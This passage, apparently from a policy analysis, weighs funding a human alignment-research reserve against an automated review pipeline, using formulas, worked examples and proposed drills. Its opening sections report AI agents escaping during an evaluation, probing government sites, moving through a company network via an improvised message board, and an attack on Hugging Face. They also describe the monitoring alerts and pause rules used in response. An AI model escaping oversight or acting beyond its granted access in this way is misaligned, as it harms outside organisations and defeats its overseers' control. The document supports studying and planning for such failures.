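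A funder should not count on such an agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, though Siddiqui notes that consensus may be hard to reach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports slowing development through both government intervention and joint action by companies. But President Trump said that month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Trump had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, so the two governments may at least be able to warn each other.

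### A sudden incident

In a sudden incident, the first decisions come within minutes. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of the September escape, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. A reservist who needed two days' notice could not have helped with that initial response.

People on the spot may also misjudge the danger. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents that were using an improvised message board to move through its network, but the staff on duty decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Nobody would have called up a reserve over an alert that OpenAI's own staff did not consider serious.

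OpenAI's teams must now pause the training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune (2026). A reserve could use a similar rule for its first step, putting reservists on standby after a serious alert unless somebody showed within a day that it was false. Reservists would leave their jobs only if the concern lasted, so most false alarms would not disrupt their employers.

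Outside experts become more useful once the immediate danger has passed. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents and was still reviewing what its models had done. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems about three weeks after training resumed. Security specialists could do much of this work while the models were switched off, because the records of the agents' actions would still exist.

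In this kind of crisis, the reserve has the advantage in the first weeks if its members have already signed confidentiality agreements and can use a secure room at the company. A pipeline can help them search the records if it runs on another company's model. The pipeline's tests become more valuable when the company is deciding whether it can safely switch its own model back on. The funder and the company could agree beforehand which outside tests a model must pass before the company restarts it.

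### Whether both would fail together

Some causes of failure would affect mainly one option. A rise in the price of computing would hurt the pipeline much more than the reserve. If employers cancelled reservists' leave, only the reserve would be hurt. If a company stopped trusting its models, it would lose the pipeline's labour, and the reservists would become more useful.

Both options depend on a company granting access and acting on what it learns. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30% chance of failing. If the causes were unrelated, both would fail 9% of the time. But if there is a 20% chance that the company shuts everyone out, and the remaining causes are unrelated, both would fail about 21% of the time. Paying for both options may therefore protect a funder much less than it expects. An access agreement that covers both people and automated researchers would reduce this shared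 risk.

The reserve may also depend on AI more than its organisers realise. Reservists who have always worked with the newest models could be much slower without them, so a failure of AI labour would weaken the human reserve as well as automated research. Organisers could test this by running one exercise a year with the best models switched off.

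## Dividing a fixed budget

A funder may have enough money either to fully fund one option, preparing automated alignment research or recruiting human reserves, or to half-fund both. The best choice depends mostly on whether research done by AI is useful before a person has checked it.

### Two ways to count research

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post, describes an assumption that people often make without stating it. Solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, people do some of it and AI does the rest, so only the total matters:

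total research = H + A

If people produce 20 useful results a week and AI produces 1,000, doubling the number of people adds only 2% to the total, and nearly all the money should go to AI labour.

The post contrasts this with a multiplicative model, in which people direct and judge the AI's work, so anything they learn now makes all of that work more useful later. One person who replied doubted that human supervision would be the bottleneck for long. They expected research to be held back more by a lack of good oversight methods, without which stronger models would be too dangerous to use.

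A stricter version of the second idea assumes that nobody can rely on a result until a person has reviewed it:

C = min(A, R)

C is the number of checked results in a week, R is the number that people have time to review, and "min" means the smaller of the two. If R is smaller, more AI labour adds nothing.

Both assumptions are extremes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research on AI as a set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. Once AI can do a large enough share of the tasks, human and AI labour add up. With 20 people and AI labour equal to another 980, that share is 98%. Below it, the tasks AI can't do limit total output. If AI could do only half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise output at most about sixfold, using Tadepalli's estimate of how well progress on one task substitutes for progress on another.

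Past data may not settle which assumption is closer to the truth. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied the related question of whether AI companies can replace computing with researchers' labour. Two versions of their model, fitted to the same four companies, implied opposite answers: that companies can do so easily, and that they can hardly do so at all.

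The bottleneck seems more realistic at present for research that needs human judgement. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a group of agents that produced 53 items for the paper's human authors to review. At three working days per item, one person would need more than seven months to review them all.

### A worked example

The following example is illustrative, and nobody has measured most of its numbers. It breaks R down into the things a funder can change:

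C = min(A, h × (N + p × e × M) / t)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Results AI produces in a week | 1,000 |
| N | Permanent staff who review results | 20 |
| h | Hours each person reviews in a week | 30 |
| t | Hours needed to review one result | 2 |
| M | Members of the reserve | 40 |
| p | Turnout, the share of members who come | 0.5 |
| e | Effectiveness of a reservist compared with a staff member | 0.7 |

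Without a reserve, the staff have 600 hours a week and check 300 results, while the other 700 wait. If they tried to look at all 1,000, they would have 36 minutes for each.

Of the 40 reservists, 20 come and do the work of 14 staff members, checking another 210 results. A pipeline that halves review time, for instance by having agents find the evidence behind each claim, lets the original staff check 600 results, 300 more than they could without it.

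| Option | Results checked in a week | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 | – |
| Reserve | 510 | 210 |
| Pipeline | 600 | 300 |
| Both | 1,000 | 700 |

The combined gain is larger than the sum of the two separate gains, 510, because the pipeline also doubles the number of results the reservists can check, from 210 to 420. Together with the 600 that staff can check, the total is 1,020, slightly more than the AI produces.

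The assumption of two hours per review has some support. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI on professional tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses *GDPval*'s figures of 109 minutes to review a piece of work and 404 minutes to do it. Alignment research could take much longer to review. If each result took three eight-hour days, as with the agents' 53 items, the 20 staff would check only 25 a week.

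Halving review time may be too optimistic. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant helped people check whether court cases met the legal requirements. It cut their review time by a little over 25% and made them more accurate. In the example, a 25% cut would add 100 results, less than half of what the reserve adds.

### When the reserve matches the pipeline

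If the two options cost the same, the reserve matches the pipeline when:

p × e = (N / M) × (t / t′ − 1)

Here t′ is the review time with the pipeline. In the example, the right-hand side is 20/40 × (2/1 − 1), which is 0.5. Turnout of 50% and effectiveness of 70% give 0.35, so the pipeline is the better choice. At the same effectiveness, 29 of the 40 members would have to come for the reserve to be better. If 90% came, as ALERT hoped, they would need to be only 56% as effective as the staff.

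The reserve's cost has to include pay after activation. Employing 20 people for six months at $150,000 a year each would cost $1.5 million, so a fair comparison would be with a pipeline that cost more than that.

The choice depends heavily on the ratio N/M, because a pipeline makes every existing reviewer faster and so is worth more to an organisation that already has many. A group with five reviewers would gain 75 results from the pipeline and 210 from the reserve of 40, if five people could manage that many newcomers. With 200 reviewers and enough AI results to keep them busy, the pipeline would add 3,000 results, more than any reserve of 40 could.

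Buying both options at full size costs twice as much as buying one. If the funder has only enough money for one and splits it equally between them, it gets 20 reservists, who do the work of seven staff members. If half the spending on the pipeline saves half as much time, each result takes an hour and a half to review and the team checks 540, fewer than with the pipeline alone. But the easiest improvements may come first, so half the spending may save more than half the time. If it cut review time to 1.2 hours, the team would check 675. An equal split beats the pipeline alone only if half the spending on the pipeline saves at least 39 of the 60 minutes that the full pipeline saves.

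### When the assumptions change

**Automatically scored problems.** Suppose an agreed test has already scored half of the 1,000 results, so they need no review. The staff can check 300 of the other 500. Either option would cover the remaining 200, so paying for both would be wasteful. If tests could score every result, the additive model would be nearly right, and the funder should buy more AI labour or more tasks.

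That describes much of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, where agents produced far more methods than people could have inspected by rerunning them. Reviewing all 1,601 at two hours each would have taken the 20 staff more than five weeks. But people first have to do enough checks to justify skipping review. Lijo calculates that 95% confidence that the error rate is below q requires about 3/q consecutive error-free checks. For a rate of 1%, that is 300 checks, a full week's work for the staff in the example. They would have to repeat the checks for each new kind of problem, and probably for each new model.

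**Without access to AI**, people would have to do the research themselves. If that takes eight hours per result, four times as long as a review, the staff produce 75 results a week. The reserve adds about 53 and the pipeline adds nothing. Even so, the reserve produces more on average only if the chance of losing access is above 63%. A funder who cares most about the worst case might choose the reserve even if that chance were much lower.

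If crunch time comes a year later than planned, part of the budget has to go to upkeep. Suppose a year's upkeep costs a quarter of the reserve's original price and half of the pipeline's, because the software and tests have to keep up with new models. The same budget then buys either 32 reservists, who add 168 results, or two thirds of the pipeline's time saving, which adds 150, so the reserve narrowly overtakes the pipeline. If the upkeep rates were reversed, the pipeline would add 200 results and the reserve 140. A funder should therefore ask for an upkeep budget before approving either one.

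A checked result can still be wrong, because reviewers can all miss the same errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI review systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all of them together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so using different systems helped more than rerunning one. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

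Suppose a tenth of the AI's results rest on a false assumption that the staff also accept. The staff will approve 30 bad results a week without the pipeline and 60 with it. Reservists from the same field would approve even more. One recruit from another field who questioned the assumption in a single result could lead the team to find all the other results that rest on it, which is worth far more than the ten or so reviews that recruit would complete in a week.

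AI reviewers can make this problem worse. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models a field in which papers share errors because their authors used the same AI. In this model, an AI reviewer that favours papers agreeing with its own answer filters out the research that would have corrected those errors.

Faster review can also be less accurate. Lijo suggests comparing the time a tool saves with the extra errors it lets through. If the pipeline saves 60 minutes per result but lets through five more errors in every hundred results, it saves time overall only if each undetected error wastes less than 20 hours of work. An error that persuaded a developer to deploy a misaligned model would do far more harm than that. The gain of 300 therefore counts only if reviewers are at least as accurate with the pipeline as without it.

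The supply of reviewers may not stay fixed either. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal whose reviewers give their time according to how much they expect it to contribute to science. When research becomes very easy to produce, the editor finds it harder to tell good work from bad, reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers, and some stop reviewing. Achim cites data from a large submission system, where the share of review invitations accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. That decline began before AI could write papers, but reservists who spent a call-up reading poor results might not return. A pipeline should filter out obvious failures before anyone sees them.

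### Rules for companies, funders and governments

An AI company should usually pay for the pipeline first. It has the newest models and many potential reviewers, and it can move its own engineers to review without asking another employer. In the example, 40 transferred engineers at full turnout would match the pipeline if they were half as effective as the regular reviewers. Outsiders would add little capacity, so the company should hire only a few, to look for errors that its staff and models share. It should also keep training junior researchers. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that people learn to judge work by doing routine versions of it, so a company that automates all the routine work may run out of reviewers.

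An outside funder should spend first on getting an agreement on access to models, because both options are worth much less without one. If the groups it supports have only a handful of reviewers, as many probably do, a small reserve is then the better choice, provided the recruits have done well in a trial. The pipeline is better if the funder supports one large organisation, or if many small groups would use the same review software. A funder that can't get access should pay for people who can do research unaided, and for test questions and descriptions of failures that will still be useful if access comes later.

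A government has few alignment researchers of its own, so the formula favours a reserve. Unlike a charity, it can also raise turnout by protecting reservists' jobs and completing their security clearances in advance. But it should secure the right to examine companies' models before it recruits many people. It could also pay for material that every reviewer needs but companies have little reason to share. Catalini and colleagues want policymakers to treat verified data as a public good, which for alignment might mean a large collection of research with known errors.

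### Cheap trials

The cheapest test is to count the AI results awaiting review at the end of each week for a month. If there are hardly any, people are not the bottleneck, and more reviewers or faster review would add almost nothing.

The next trial would measure review time and effectiveness. Six alignment researchers and six candidates from other fields could each review ten AI results, five with AI assistance and five without, in random order. At two hours per review and Anthropic's rate of $150 an hour, their time would cost $36,000. The organisers would plant errors in some of the results, as in the exercise Bowkis and colleagues propose, and record how long each review took, how many errors the reviewer found and how many false alarms they raised. If candidates find seven errors in the time the researchers take to find ten, their effectiveness is 0.7.

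The organisers should design the errors carefully. Litvak's first set was so easy that the AI systems found nearly all of them, and he had to delete information as well as insert mistakes. He also had no measure of false alarms. The organisers could measure them by including results that experts had already checked thoroughly. Some errors should be subtle and others obvious, since *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI was generally better at detecting more severe errors.

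Reviewers should not be told how reliable the agent is supposed to be. Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer checked far fewer numbers and let an error through in 22.5% of cases, compared with none when it was told the true rate. Human reviewers might react less strongly, but the risk is easy to avoid.

The organisers could add a third condition in which AI leads the review and people only assist. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomised study of 103 teams that checked whether research was reproducible. Teams without AI scored 94%, teams with AI assistance 91%, and teams led by AI about 37%. A pipeline that saved time by putting AI in charge might lose most of the benefit of review.

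An unannounced call-up would measure turnout. Estonia has run such exercises for its military reservists since 2016. nra.lv's *Igaunija pēkšņi izsauc savus rezervistus* (2026) reports that the latest one began on 3 December, and that the organisers planned it well ahead but gave the reservists little notice. An alignment reserve could run one too, after telling employers to expect a two-day call-up at some point in the year. If 20 people came, paying them $150 an hour for two eight-hour days would cost $48,000.

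The organisers should measure turnout as a share of everyone on the list. ERR News' *Gallery* reports 77% turnout for Estonia's exercise in October 2019, but that is a share of only the 1,902 people who received the summons. Of the 2,170 whom the army tried to call, 67% came. The organisers should also send test alerts at different hours. *Ciltius, Altius, Fortius! Our Olympic games* reports that before the Paris Olympics, more than 80% of hospital staff answered test alerts during the day but only 3% answered at night, because their phones were on silent.

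Arriving is only part of the test. The reservists should also start work on a problem they haven't practised, because people can follow a familiar routine well and still miss an unfamiliar danger. In *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness*, Kyaw, Foote and colleagues (2026) sent actors with symptoms of bird flu to hospitals and clinics. Staff asked about symptoms in 93% of the 73 drills, but they asked a question specific to bird flu at screening in only about 10%.

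More people will probably come to a two-day drill than would come for six months, so a poor result is more informative to a funder than a good one. If 20 of 40 came, the true turnout would probably be between about 35% and 65%. At 70% effectiveness, even 65% turnout would fall short of the break-even point in the example.

| Result of the trial | What the funder should change |
|---|---|
| Few AI results are waiting for review | Buy AI labour or new tasks instead of review capacity |
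| AI assistance saves less than 41% of review time | Prefer the reserve, if turnout times effectiveness is still 0.35 |
| AI assistance makes reviewers miss more errors | Redesign the pipeline before paying for more of it |
| Candidates are less than half as effective as staff | Train them first, since even full turnout wouldn't match the pipeline |
| Candidates find errors that staff and AI both miss | Recruit a few people from that field, whatever the other results |
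| Fewer than 29 of 40 reservists come | Prefer the pipeline, if it halves review time and effectiveness is 0.7 |

The percentages and headcounts in the table apply to a team of 20 with a reserve of 40, so another organisation would have to put its own numbers into the formula. It should run the timed review before the call-up, because the review needs only 12 people and may show that the candidates aren't ready to be called.
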